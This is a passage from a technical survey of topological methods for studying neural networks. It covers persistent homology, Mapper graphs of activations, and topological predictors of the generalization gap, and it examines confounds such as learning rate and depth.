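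The theory implies that two merged neurons have the same activation on every input, because their incoming weights are the same. Their correlation in a neuron graph is then 1, and they join at the start of the filtration. A large learning rate could therefore lower the β0 curve, as dropout did in the 2022 experiment. Anyone using neuron graphs to compare regularizers should keep the learning rate the same in all groups, or vary it separately. Yang and colleagues did not measure activations or compare generalization gaps, so their results don't show whether merging neurons helps a network on unseen data.

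### Regions of equal activation pattern

A coarser description of a ReLU network's activations records only whether each neuron is on or off. Each on–off pattern corresponds to one of the convex regions of input space in which Beshkov looked for merged points. In *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns*, Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues (2025) build a graph with one node per region and an edge between two regions whose patterns differ in a single neuron. They then split the graph in two with the Fiedler vector, a standard tool that assigns each node a number whose sign determines its group, so that few edges run between the groups.

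They tried this on two small problems with inputs in the plane, one with two concentric circles and the other with two interlocking arcs. The plain split disagreed with the class labels in 19% of the regions that contained training data for the circles and in 10% for the arcs. When each node had a weight of one plus the number of training points in its region, the split matched the labels in every region. The method used only the positions of the training points and the network's regions, so the regions carry information about the boundary between classes. However, the networks had at most 15 hidden neurons, and the number of regions grows too fast for the method to handle large networks.

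Bosca and colleagues describe both networks as grokking because the final loss is low and small regions crowd around the boundary between classes, which earlier work had associated with grokking. They do not report a delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, so these experiments are not evidence about grokking in the usual sense.

In a second experiment, they trained networks to predict the motion of an oscillator and tracked the regions during training. The numbers of regions, edges and corners tended to fall, and changed abruptly when the training loss spiked. To obtain Betti curves, they added all the corners in random order, then the edges, then the regions. The peak of β0 is the number of corners. The peak of β1 is the number of regions, because every region is an unfilled loop once all the edges are in place. These peaks therefore give no more information than counting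 the corners and regions. The study did not vary weight decay or any other regularizer.

### Persistent entropy during training

Both the longest bar and total persistence leave out how persistence is shared among the bars. Persistent entropy, which Malhotra and colleagues computed for language models under the name persistence entropy, captures this. If bar i makes up a fraction p_i of total persistence, then

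E = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Rescaling the point cloud does not change the entropy of its barcode. The entropy is 0 for the 113 numbers on one circle, which give a single bar. The same numbers on two circles give 114 bars and an entropy of 4.66, close to the maximum of ln 114 ≈ 4.74. A fall in entropy therefore indicates that a few loops have come to dominate the barcode, but a network can also learn a perfect rule whose barcode has high entropy.

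Gutiérrez-del-Pozo, Rucco and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2026), in *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions*, prove how far persistent entropy must fall when a barcode changes from many bars of comparable length to a few dominant ones. They apply the result to the 3 × 3 filters of convolutional networks, which are small grids of weights that slide across an image. Gabrielsson and Carlsson had already found that trained filters, treated as points in nine dimensions, gather around circles. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo et al. study when these circles form during training.

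For MNIST, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues pooled the first-layer filters of 100 networks, removed differences in their average and size, kept the densest 30% and discarded bars shorter than 0.15. Up to step 100, at least 32 bars each held 2.8% or more of the total length, so the entropy was at least 3.37. After step 500, no more than two bars remained, so the entropy was at most ln 2, or 0.69, a drop of at least 2.68. A second loop joined the first from about step 6,000, after test accuracy had reached 99%. The second layer instead went from a few dominant loops to many.

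On CIFAR-10, the first-layer loop became clear only after about 10,000 steps, when accuracy had levelled off. This contrast with MNIST cannot be attributed to regularization, because the images and the optimizer also differed, and any of the three could have delayed the loop. The MNIST networks trained with Adam, 50% dropout and no weight decay, while the CIFAR-10 networks used ordinary gradient descent with momentum and a weight decay of 0.0001. Pooling the filters also gives only one barcode per step for all 100 networks, so the method can't measure how much the timing varies between networks. Computing the entropy separately for each network, on one dataset and with only the regularizer changed, would allow a comparison of regularizers, but a single MNIST network has just 64 first-layer filters, which may be too few to show a circle.

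## Mapper graphs of activations

Mapper, which Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson introduced in 2007, turns a cloud of activations into a graph whose nodes are small groups of similar points. The graph records which images are in each group, whereas a barcode records how long each loop lasts but not which images form it. In the last layers of image classifiers, the graphs branch into separate classes. The graphs depend on settings that researchers mostly tune by hand. The closest study to a comparison of regularizers changed the images along with the training method.

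### Building the graph

Mapper has four steps.

1. Choose a function, called the lens, that gives each point a number.
2. Cover the range of the lens with overlapping intervals.
3. Cluster the points in each interval separately. Each cluster becomes a node.
4. Join two nodes if they share at least one point.

In a small example, eight points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, at (±0.92, ±0.38) and (±0.38, ±0.92). The lens is each point's height. Three intervals, each 0.8 wide, cover the heights from −1 to 1, and adjacent intervals overlap by a quarter of their width. The clustering rule links points up to 0.8 apart, which is just enough to link neighbours on the circle.

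| Heights | Points in the interval | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1 | the upper four | top |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | two on the left, two on the right | left, right |
| −1 to −0.2 | the lower four | bottom |

The top and bottom nodes each share one point with the left node and one with the right. The graph therefore has four nodes joined in a loop, like the ring itself.

### Branches in an image classifier

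*TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) applied Mapper to InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each convolutional layer outputs a vector of activations for every position in a grid, which in one middle layer is 14 by 14. For each of 300,000 images, the researchers picked one position at random, avoiding the edges. Each point is therefore the activation vector for one patch of an image, so two photographs of dogs might contribute an ear and some grass.

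The lens was the length of the activation vector, and its range was divided into 70 intervals. The clustering algorithm was DBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and discards isolated ones. In a middle layer, a node of 381 activations, from images of rugby players, elephants and other subjects, split into two branches. One contained patches resembling animal legs and the other human faces. In a later layer, birds branched off from mammals. The graphs also contained loops, including one whose six nodes covered the fur, ears, eyes and noses of dogs and foxes.

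Rathore and colleagues checked whether the split between legs and faces was real by projecting the activations onto their two directions of greatest variance. No branches were visible when they projected all 300,000 points, but when they projected only the 86,000 around the split, the points from the branches formed clusters distinct from their neighbours. This is stronger evidence for the groups than for the branching. Mapper builds its nodes from dense clusters, so the points would probably separate somewhat even if Mapper's settings had produced the connections between nodes.

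### Sampling, noise and purity

In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested whether the choice of positions affects the mapper graphs. They recorded activations from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using all 50,000 training images. They built separate graphs from activations at one random position per image, at all positions, and at the positions that respond most to the foreground or to the background.

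In the last convolutional layer, mixed-class nodes with short activation vectors filled the centre of the graph, and single-class branches with longer vectors spread outward. Random and full sampling gave similar branches, and both showed less separation in earlier layers. With foreground positions, the branches were already clear one layer earlier. Background positions also separated the classes, which Purvine and colleagues take as a sign that background pixels help the network to classify. The separation could also arise because each position in a late layer responds to a large area of the image, which usually includes part of the object.

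Mapper detects these branches, which Betti numbers omit because they count only connected pieces and holes. A star with ten arms is one piece with no loops, so it has the same Betti numbers as a solid ball, and an ordinary barcode could fail to show a change from one to the other. Wheeler and colleagues also found something similar on MNIST using local homology.

To measure the separation, Purvine and colleagues define the purity of a node as 1/c, where c is the number of classes in it. Purity tended to rise with depth. A single stray image can halve the score, so a node with 99 deer and one horse scores only 0.5. Purity also depends on node size. Five images drawn at random from ten equally common classes contain about four classes on average, while fifty contain almost all ten. If clusters are smaller in later layers, purity can rise without better separation. Shuffling the class labels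 among the points and recomputing purity would measure this effect.

Purvine and colleagues also added random noise to the images. The graph of the last layer barely changed at a standard deviation of 0.1, but the classes became harder to tell apart as the noise increased. They explain in an appendix that they kept the clustering distance chosen for the clean images. Some of the change could therefore come from noise making the cloud larger or smaller.

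### The same layers in a hundred networks

All the CIFAR-10 graphs came from a single trained network. To test whether another training run would give similar activations, Purvine and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-18 networks from different random starts and analyzed their activations with persistent homology. For each layer, they took the activation vector with the largest norm from each of 1,000 test images and computed a barcode from these vectors. They compared layers by the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects two persistence diagrams onto lines at many angles and combines the distances between the projections.

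A layer's distances to the other layers of its own network correlated closely with its distances to the layers of another network (0.91 on average). Purvine and colleagues conclude that the topological structures do not depend on the training run, but the result concerns only the distances between layers, not the structures themselves. They do not describe rescaling the point clouds, so if activations are consistently larger in some layers than in others, size alone could produce the same pattern in every network.

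The measure also failed a second test, which examined whether it could detect the loss of important information from a layer. The researchers removed principal components from each layer's cloud and checked whether the distance to the original cloud exceeded the usual distance between the same layer in two networks. The result depended heavily on the layer's depth. In a comparison of regularizers, a small distance by this measure would therefore be weak evidence that two networks have similar activations.

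### Adversarial training

Among Mapper studies, the nearest to a comparison of regularizers is by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Visualizing and Analyzing the Topology of Neuron Activations in Deep Adversarial Training*. Adversarial training replaces each training image x with the nearby image ξ that the network currently handles worst:

minimize over w the average of max L(ξ, y; w), where ‖ξ − x‖ ≤ ε

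Here w stands for the weights, y for the correct label and ε for the largest change allowed, which Zhou and colleagues call the attack level. Training alternates between searching for damaging changes to the images and adjusting the weights to classify the changed images correctly. Adversarial training aims for accuracy on images that someone has altered on purpose, whereas dropout and weight decay don't change the training images and are meant to improve accuracy on new, ordinary images.

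Zhou and colleagues used a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and built graphs from the last layer. Their purity score uses the proportions p_k of the classes in a node:

purity = 1 − (−Σ p_k ln p_k) / ln 10

The score is 1 when all the points in a node belong to one class and 0 when the ten classes are equally common. A node with 99 deer and one horse scores 0.98.

In the ordinary MNIST network, mixed nodes occurred where two digits look alike, such as 2 and 7, but the network still classified most of the images in these nodes correctly. After adversarial training with a low attack level, some nodes contained misclassified images, including 3s classified as 7s. At a higher attack level, these errors remained and new ones appeared. On CIFAR-10, average purity fell as the attack level rose from 0.01 to 0.3. At 0.3, accuracy was 99% on the training data and 79.4%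 on the test data.

Lower purity was thus associated with a larger gap between training and test accuracy, but this comparison doesn't establish that adversarial training lowered the purity. The graph of the ordinary network came from clean images and those of the adversarially trained networks from attacked images, so the attacks alone could have mixed the classes. Recording activations from both kinds of network on both sets of images would separate the two effects.

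Zhou and colleagues see the mixed nodes, together with the high training accuracy, as a sign of overfitting. The mixed nodes could also come from the sampling. Each CIFAR-10 point comes from one of 16 positions in the last convolutional layer. A ResNet averages all the positions before it classifies an image, so a single position can be ambiguous even when the average is clear.

They also tried to improve the networks by training a second network on images from the graph's low-accuracy nodes and using it for test images whose activations fell near those nodes. On MNIST with the standard intervals, this raised accuracy under the stronger type of attack by 0.15 to 0.51 percentage points, averaged over two random starts. It did not clearly improve accuracy on CIFAR-10. A fair baseline for the MNIST gain would be a second network trained on misclassified images chosen without the graph.

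### Language models and sparse autoencoders

Carlsson and colleagues argue in *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that applying these methods directly to the weights or activations of a large language model gives limited insight. They recommend first using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activation vectors from a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. They applied a variant of Mapper to such features from GPT-2-small, an early language model. Three successive nodes in the graph contained features for increasingly explicit relationships, first phrases like "attributed to", then "connect" and "belong", and finally "in conjunction with".

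The points in this graph are features, not inputs, so the graph resembles a neuron graph more than an input cloud. It also depends on the measure of similarity. The graphs in the post use correlations between features across a body of text. A notebook released later uses the features' decoder vectors, which are the directions the features add to the reconstruction, and its graphs look somewhat different. According to the post, features that are often active together can still have dissimilar decoder vectors.

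The claim about raw activations is too strong for at least one model. Rathore and colleagues built Mapper graphs directly from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, for about 82,000 words and punctuation marks. In the last layer, "me" branched away from "my", and in the ninth layer, uses of "in" for time and for place appeared on different branches. However, the researchers and a language expert picked out these branches by looking through graphs made with various settings. Neither group compared scores for raw activations and autoencoder features on the same model.

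Using autoencoders to compare regularizers would require training several on each network's activations, because two autoencoders can learn different features even from the same activations.

### How much the settings matter

The ring of eight points shows how easily a loop can vanish. Each row of the table makes one change to the original construction.

| Change | Resulting graph |
|---|---|
| Clustering distance 0.7 instead of 0.8 | eight separate pieces |
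| Clustering distance 1.9 | a chain of three nodes |
| Overlap of 10% instead of 25% | two unconnected nodes |
| Lens is the distance from the centre | a single node |
| Ring rotated by 2 degrees | two unconnected pairs of nodes |

With the other settings fixed, the loop appears in the Mapper graph for clustering distances from 0.77 to 1.85, which in this example are also the loop's birth and death values in the ring's barcode. A barcode therefore gives the whole range of distances, rather than showing the result for only one as a Mapper graph does.

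The rotation moves each point by only 0.035 and leaves all the distances unchanged, so the barcode stays the same. The graph breaks because two of the four shared points leave the middle interval. The change of lens matters for the published work because all the image studies above use the length of the activation vector as the lens, which makes a ring centred on the origin look like a single clump.

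Published examples also rely on different settings. In the last layer of a ResNet-18, Rathore and colleagues found a split between horses and deer with 40 intervals and 20% overlap, and a split between frogs and cats with 100 intervals and 40% overlap. They warn that users may adjust the settings until they see what they want. Purvine and colleagues tuned both settings by hand, as did Zhou and colleagues.

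The clustering distance is easier to choose by rule. All three groups measured each point's distance to a near neighbour, usually the fifth nearest, sorted these distances, and used the value where the sorted curve bends. This value grows and shrinks with the spread of the points. Rathore and colleagues also tried a fixed distance of 1,000 for every layer, although the rule gave values from 260 to 1,750. With a fixed distance, weight decay could merge nodes merely by shrinking the activations.

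Rathore and colleagues cite a method for choosing Mapper's settings and a proof that graphs from two samples of the same distribution are close, but both rest on assumptions about the data that are hard to verify for activations. Researchers usually try a grid of settings and keep those that give stable structures. Reporting how often a branch appears across the whole grid would be more informative than showing one graph that contains it. Repeating the count on random points with the same class means and covariances would show how often to expect a branch in data without any finer structure.

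Comparing regularizers would also require a distance between graphs, so that differences between training methods can be compared with differences between random initializations. *Comparing Mapper Graphs of Artificial Neuron Activations* (Zhou, Jenne and colleagues, 2023) defines one using optimal transport, which measures how much mass must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The paper applies this distance to track changes between the layers of convolutional networks.

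## Predicting the generalization gap from topology

If a regularizer improves a network by changing its topology, topology should predict how well networks generalize. Several groups have tested this using neuron graphs, weights, and the path the weights take during training. Most of these studies define the generalization gap as training accuracy minus test accuracy, so a larger gap means more overfitting. Many of the reported correlations are strong, but the networks compared usually differed in architecture, learning rate or amount of training data, and each of these can change the topology and the gap separately. In the most careful test, much of the correlation disappeared or changed sign after the researchers accounted for the learning rate.

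### Loops in neuron graphs

Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, tried to estimate a network's test performance from its training images alone. They build a neuron graph, using the mean output of each filter as a single node in convolutional layers, and compute the barcode of its loops. They then average over the C loops:

life λ = (1/C) Σ (d − b)

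midlife μ = (1/C) Σ (b + d)/2

In the earlier graph of four neurons, with 1 − |r| as the distance, the only loop lasts from 0.6 to 0.8, so its life is 0.2 and its midlife is 0.7. The predicted gap is c₁λ + c₂μ + c₃, where the three constants come from networks with known test performance. (The printed formula uses the correlation itself as the distance, which would join the least correlated neurons first, but the text describes joining highly correlated ones.)

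They tested six object recognition architectures on four photo datasets, as well as networks that recognize facial movements and networks that label every pixel of an image. On average, life had a correlation of −0.76 with the generalization gap, and midlife had a correlation of 0.82. When they left each network out of the fit in turn and predicted its test performance, the average error was 8.45 percentage points for object recognition, 5.52 for facial movements and 4.60 for pixel labelling.

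A labelled test set is far more accurate than these predictions, although Corneanu and colleagues describe the two as equally accurate. About 20 randomly chosen labelled images would estimate a network's accuracy with an average error of 8.45 points. The predictions were also less reliable on unfamiliar data. When the researchers left out a whole collection of photographs, the average error ranged from 4.8 to 22.5 points, depending on the architecture and the collection.

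They produced a range of gaps by training on 100%, 50% or 30% of the available data at three learning rates. A network trained on fewer images usually has a larger gap, so the amount of data might have predicted the gap without any topology, but the study does not include that baseline. It also used no dropout and used batch normalization only in ResNet, so it does not test regularizers.

### A hundred and fifty networks from a competition

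*Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to larger networks and compared it with strong alternatives. Its authors included Corneanu and the three researchers who wrote the 2023 survey. They used 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 trained on SVHN, all from a 2020 competition on predicting generalization. For each network, they computed correlations over 2,000 training images and built 20 graphs, each from a sample of 3,000 neurons.

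The sampling partly brings back the scale problem that correlations avoid. A neuron is more likely to be sampled if it often has the largest activation in the whole network. A regularizer that changes the relative size of activations in different layers could therefore change which layers the graph represents.

They fitted a linear model to half of the networks, scored it on the other half, and repeated this with different splits. The table compares their best model for each dataset with models based on the three winning entries of the competition. A negative R² means that predicting the average gap for every network would have worked better.

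| Method | R² on CIFAR-10 | R² on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Topological summaries | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Always Generalize (robustness to altered images) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Interpex (consistency of internal representations) | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| BrAIn (graph of internal representations) | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Topology came second on both datasets, and only Always Generalize did as well on both. The comparison favours topology, however. Ballester and colleagues tried eleven combinations of summaries, each for pieces, loops and both together, and the table shows the best of these 33 for each dataset. On CIFAR-10 the second-best of the 33 reached only 0.43. The best used the means and standard deviations of births and deaths, along with their squares. Since β0 bars all start at 0, this gives 12 informative numbers per network. The model was fitted to 48 networks, while each competitor supplied a single score.

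Simple averages over all the bars predicted the gap better than persistence entropy or a list of the ten longest bars. This suggests that short bars, usually treated as noise, carry information here. The average death of the β0 bars equals 1 minus the average correlation along the maximum spanning tree, so mean |r| would be a natural baseline.

Depth is a more serious problem. In plots of the gap against the average death, the networks form separate clusters according to their number of convolutional blocks or layers. Ballester and colleagues note that depth strongly influences the gap, but they do not compare their models with one that uses depth alone. Among networks of the same depth, they found that later and more uniform deaths accompanied better performance. This is better evidence than the overall R² because depth cannot explain it, although other training settings could.

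The pattern does not carry over easily to regularizers. Later β0 deaths mean weaker correlations between neurons, which should go with better performance if the pattern holds. Batch normalization fit this pattern in the 2022 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where it weakened correlations and raised accuracy. Dropout also raised accuracy, even though it strengthened correlations.

### Following the weights without a validation set

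In *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set*, Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021) criticized the method of Corneanu's group because its errors are too large for practical use and because fitting the line requires some test data. Their own method uses only the weights. After every training step, they turn the fully connected layers into a directed graph, reversing an edge if its weight is negative, and compute the graph's persistence diagram. They then measure the distance between this diagram and the previous step's, and add up these distances over training.

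The table gives the average correlation between this running total and validation accuracy. The networks in the CNN rows have convolutional layers with frozen weights before the fully connected layers.

| Dataset and network | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.89 |
| Reuters news texts | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100, fully connected | 0.84 |
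| CIFAR-100, CNN | 0.61 |

According to the paper's text, all six averages are above 0.8, but three of them are lower. The paper's table also gives results identical to four decimal places for two different distance measures, which is probably a copying error.

Even the high correlations are weak evidence. A running total can only rise, and validation accuracy usually rises during training too. If accuracy follows the curve 1 − e^(−t/5) at 20 equally spaced times, its correlation with time alone is 0.90. Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues also used 20 points, so the epoch number might have correlated with accuracy as strongly as the topological measure did. Like neural persistence used as a stopping rule, the measure may mainly detect that the network has stopped changing.

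The experiments used dropout rates from 0 to 80%, and the curves differed between settings. The correlation was low at very high dropout, where the network failed to learn properly. But a correlation within one training run cannot show whether the dropout setting with the smallest generalization gap also has a distinctive topology.

### The dimension of a training path

A different approach treats all the weights of a network as one point. Each training step moves the point, and its successive positions form a cloud. In *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021) propose that a network generalizes worse when this cloud has a higher intrinsic dimension.

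For a finite set of points X, let E_α(X) be the sum of the lengths of its finite β0 bars, each raised to the power α. Since these bars match the edges of a minimum spanning tree,

E_α(X) = Σ |e|^α

where the sum runs over the tree's edges e. The persistent homology dimension of a set S is the smallest α for which E_α stays below some fixed limit, whichever finite set of points one takes from S. (Strictly, it is the infimum of all such α.)

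If n + 1 points are evenly spaced along a line segment of length 1, the tree has n edges of length 1/n, so E_α = n · (1/n)^α = n^(1−α). This stays bounded as n grows only if α is at least 1, so the segment has dimension 1. In a unit square, n points on a grid are about 1/√n apart, which gives E_α ≈ n^(1−α/2) and a dimension of 2. A crinkled path can have a dimension that isn't a whole number.

The same calculation can also estimate the dimension. Birdal and colleagues draw samples of different sizes n from the path, compute E₁ for each, and plot log E₁ against log n. If the slope is m, the estimated dimension is 1/(1 − m). For the square, the slope is ½, so the dimension is 2. For simulated random paths with known dimensions between 1 and 2, the estimates were close but slightly too high. On a real training run, the method measures how the tree's length grows over a limited range of sample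 sizes, rather than the strictly defined dimension, which is 0 for any finite set of steps.

### Why dimension might limit the gap

A network's average loss on n training examples is a noisy estimate of its expected loss on new data. The error is of order 1/√n for a single network chosen in advance. The largest error among N such networks is of order √(log N / n), because a larger collection is more likely to contain a network whose training loss is low by chance.

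A continuous path contains infinitely many networks. If the loss cannot change too fast as the weights move, though, one network can stand in for all those within a small distance δ. The number of stand-ins needed to cover a path of dimension D grows roughly like (1/δ)^D, so D·log(1/δ) takes the place of log N. In 2020 Umut Şimşekli and colleagues used this idea to connect generalization to fractal dimension. Birdal and colleagues combined it with a theorem that the covering dimension equals the one defined by spanning trees, which let them drop several assumptions about how training behaves. For n large enough, with probability at least 1 − γ,

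worst gap on the path ≤ 2B √( [ (D + 1) · log²(nL²) + log(7M/γ) ] / n )

The gap here is the difference in loss, and B is the largest possible loss. L limits how fast the loss can change with the weights, and M measures how strongly the path depends on the training data.

M is the weak point, because nobody knows how large it is for a real network. If log M reached n/4, the right-hand side would be at least B, and the bound would be useless because the gap cannot exceed B anyway. Even with a small M, the theorem does not imply that dimension and gap rise together, because an upper bound allows a path with a high dimension and a tiny gap. Evidence for that correlation has to come from experiments.

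Birdal and colleagues trained AlexNet (an early image classifier), two fully connected networks and a nine-layer convolutional network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied the learning rate and batch size, and measured the dimension over the last 200 steps (1,000 for AlexNet). Networks with lower dimension generally had higher test accuracy. They also compared dimension with the generalization gap using Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of pairs of networks that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the coefficient was 0.933, 0.357 and 0.733 at batch sizes of 64, 100 and 128, with an average p-value of 0.0157.

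Fixing the batch size rules it out as an explanation, but the learning rate still varied within each comparison. They also tried to compare their measure with that of Corneanu's group, but found that correlation-based distances were numerically fragile and often gave degenerate barcodes.

### A confound in miniature

The following numbers are invented. They give a topological score and a generalization gap in percentage points for each of twelve networks, four at each of three strengths of weight decay.

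| Weight decay (invented data) | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | score 28, gap 11 | score 28, gap 13 | score 32, gap 11 | score 32, gap 13 |
| Medium | score 18, gap 7 | score 18, gap 9 | score 22, gap 7 | score 22, gap 9 |
| Strong | score 8, gap 3 | score 8, gap 5 | score 12, gap 3 | score 12, gap 5 |

The correlation between score and generalization gap is 0.93 across all twelve networks, but exactly 0 among networks trained with the same strength of weight decay. Weight decay lowers both the score and the gap, but once a network's weight decay is known, its score doesn't help predict the gap.

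From one regularization strength to the next, the score falls by 10 and the gap by 4 points. If the score controlled the gap, a score difference of 4 at the same strength should produce a gap difference of 1.6 points, but the actual difference is 0. Real data are harder to interpret. If scores at a fixed strength differ mostly because of measurement error, they will correlate only weakly with the gap even when topology matters.

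### Accounting for the learning rate

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, looked for this kind of confound in the dimension of training paths. They trained networks at each combination of six learning rates and six batch sizes. They trained fully connected networks with five or seven layers to predict Californian house prices or classify MNIST digits, using ten random starts per setting, and AlexNet to classify CIFAR-10 images, using one random start per setting. After each network converged, they trained it for another 5,000 steps and computed the dimension of that part of the path.

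They used two distances between points on the path. One is the Euclidean distance between weight vectors. The other, which Benjamin Dupuis and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the average change in loss over the training examples. The table gives rank correlations with the generalization gap for these and for two simple alternatives, the norm of the final weights and the learning rate divided by the batch size. For house prices, the generalization gap is a gap in loss.

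| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Weight norm | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

The dimensions correlate well with the gap in most rows, but the weight norm correlates more strongly in every row. The weight norm would still make a poor general measure, because the sign of its correlation differs between house prices and images. On the image tasks, two numbers that the researcher chooses before training predict the gap better than anything measured from the path, as the last column shows.

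Tan and colleagues then computed partial correlations. At each batch size, they fitted the dimension and the gap separately to the learning rate, then correlated the residuals. If the learning rate explains the whole relation, the residuals should be uncorrelated. They calculated p-values with a permutation test, which measures how often randomly shuffled data give a correlation at least as large. They ran 24 tests for each kind of dimension, covering four combinations of network and data (none with AlexNet) at six batch sizes. The numbers of tests with p-values below 0.05 for the rank correlation are as follows.

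| Dimension | Positive correlation | Negative correlation | None detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Loss-based | 10 | 7 | 7 |

Tan and colleagues suggest that the loss-based dimension may be the better measure, since the learning rate explained its correlation in fewer cases. But in seven of the 17 cases where a correlation remained, a higher dimension went with a smaller gap, contrary to the theory. All seven came from the house-price data. For the five-layer network trained on that data, the loss-based dimension's correlation with the gap was 0.78 overall, but −0.65 at a batch size of 200 after removing the effect of the learning rate. This is worse than in the invented example, where the correlation only fell to zero.

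Partial correlation can miss a confound if the effect of the learning rate is curved, because it removes only the linear part of that effect. Conditional mutual information avoids this problem. It measures how much information the dimension adds about the gap once the learning rate is known, and it is zero only if the dimension adds none. Tan and colleagues compared its value with those they got after shuffling results among networks with the same settings. On MNIST, 20 of the 24 tests detected no remaining relation between the dimension and the gap. On house prices, most tests did detect a relation, but it was often the opposite of the one expected.

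Tan and colleagues treat the MNIST results as showing conditional independence, which is too strong. Each batch size has 60 networks, only ten at each learning rate, so the test could easily miss a moderate relation. There may be one in the seven-layer MNIST network, since the partial correlation for the loss-based dimension stayed positive at all six batch sizes.

They suggest that the learning rate affects the dimension because it shapes the path. If a larger learning rate only stretched the path, multiplying every distance by the same number, it would add a constant to log E₁ and leave the slope unchanged, so the estimated dimension would stay the same. The learning rate must therefore also change how the path turns and doubles back.

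### Bad starting points and wider networks

In the next experiment, Tan and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.01 and the batch size at 128. They first trained networks to memorize random labels, then trained them on the correct labels. This method, called adversarial initialization, produces networks that fit the training data but generalize poorly. They compared these with networks started from ordinary random weights, using 20 or 30 random starts for each.

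On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet networks that generalized worse had a higher dimension, as the theory predicts. For a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and the five-layer network on MNIST, the networks that generalized worse had a lower dimension under both distances. These failures are stronger evidence than the correlations on the grid, because the researchers changed the gap on purpose while keeping the training settings the same. The bound may still hold. Memorizing random labels could make the path depend more on the training data, and the term with M might then account for the larger gap.

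The last experiment varied the width of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. As the network got wider, test accuracy rose, fell and rose again, a pattern known as double descent, while the generalization gap changed steadily in one direction. The Euclidean dimension also showed double descent, so it followed test accuracy instead of the gap. The loss-based dimension was unstable and followed neither. The experiment used only three random starts for each width.

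This result also changes how to read the grid experiments on images. All of those networks reached 100% training accuracy, so the generalization gap equaled the test error, and any measure of one was also a measure of the other. Varying the width made the two differ, because the narrowest networks did not fit all their training data.

Tan and colleagues left out dropout, weight decay and batch normalization to stay within the assumptions of the theory. Their experiments therefore show how the learning rate and batch size create a confound, but do not test whether the dimension predicts the effect of a regularizer. The researchers also found no pattern that explains when the dimension works.

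### Newer bounds and the same confound

Later theory has mostly replaced the dimension with other measures of the path. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* uses E_α itself and positive magnitude, which roughly measures how many distinct points the path contains at a given scale. Both had higher average correlations with the gap than the persistent homology dimension, across a range of networks and datasets.

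The score used in that comparison, the granulated Kendall coefficient, is meant to limit the influence of training settings. It computes the rank correlation while one setting varies and the others stay fixed, then averages the results. But the setting that varies can still drive both quantities, so the score would not remove the confound in the invented example, where only weight decay varies. The same problem appears in Tan and colleagues' results, where the learning rate divided by the batch size has a granulated coefficient of −0.94 for AlexNet, even though it is computed only from training settings.

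Unlike the dimension, E₁ grows when the whole path is stretched, so it can depend directly on the size of the training steps. Comparing E₁ between learning rates therefore requires the same control for scale as comparing total persistence between input clouds.

Another line of work addresses the unknown dependence on the data. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, summarize most of these bounds in one template:

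worst gap ≲ √( (complexity of the path + dependence on the data + log(1/ζ)) / n )

where 1 − ζ is the probability that the bound holds. The topological measures supply only the complexity. If the dependence on the data is much larger, or changes with the training settings, complexity may say little about the gap.

*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the dependence term, which nobody could compute, with a stability parameter β. This parameter measures how much the losses along the path can change when one training example is replaced. Up to a constant factor, the bound on the average worst gap is β^(1/3) · (1 + the average of √(log C)), where C is the complexity. In the paper's experiments, β fell as the training set grew. If it fell like 1/n, β^(1/3) would be about 0.027 for 50,000 examples, compared with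 0.0045 for 1/√n, so the guarantee improves slowly. The learning rate can affect both stability and complexity, so a correlation between C and the gap still needs a control.

Newer experiments find similar correlations in other models. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* reports that the 2025 study's topological measures correlate well with the gap in image-generating models, although E₁ gave more mixed results on MNIST. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the correlation between E_α and the gap as consistent across training runs. A confound could also produce a consistent correlation across runs with different settings.

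*Categorical Invariants of Learning Dynamics* (2025) uses the uncontrolled design. It measures the persistence of the loss landscape around the final weights of 50 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and reports that a linear fit to this persistence predicts the gap with an R² of 0.82. The networks differed in learning rate, batch size and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Augmentation is a regularizer, so it could have reduced the gap and separately changed the landscape.

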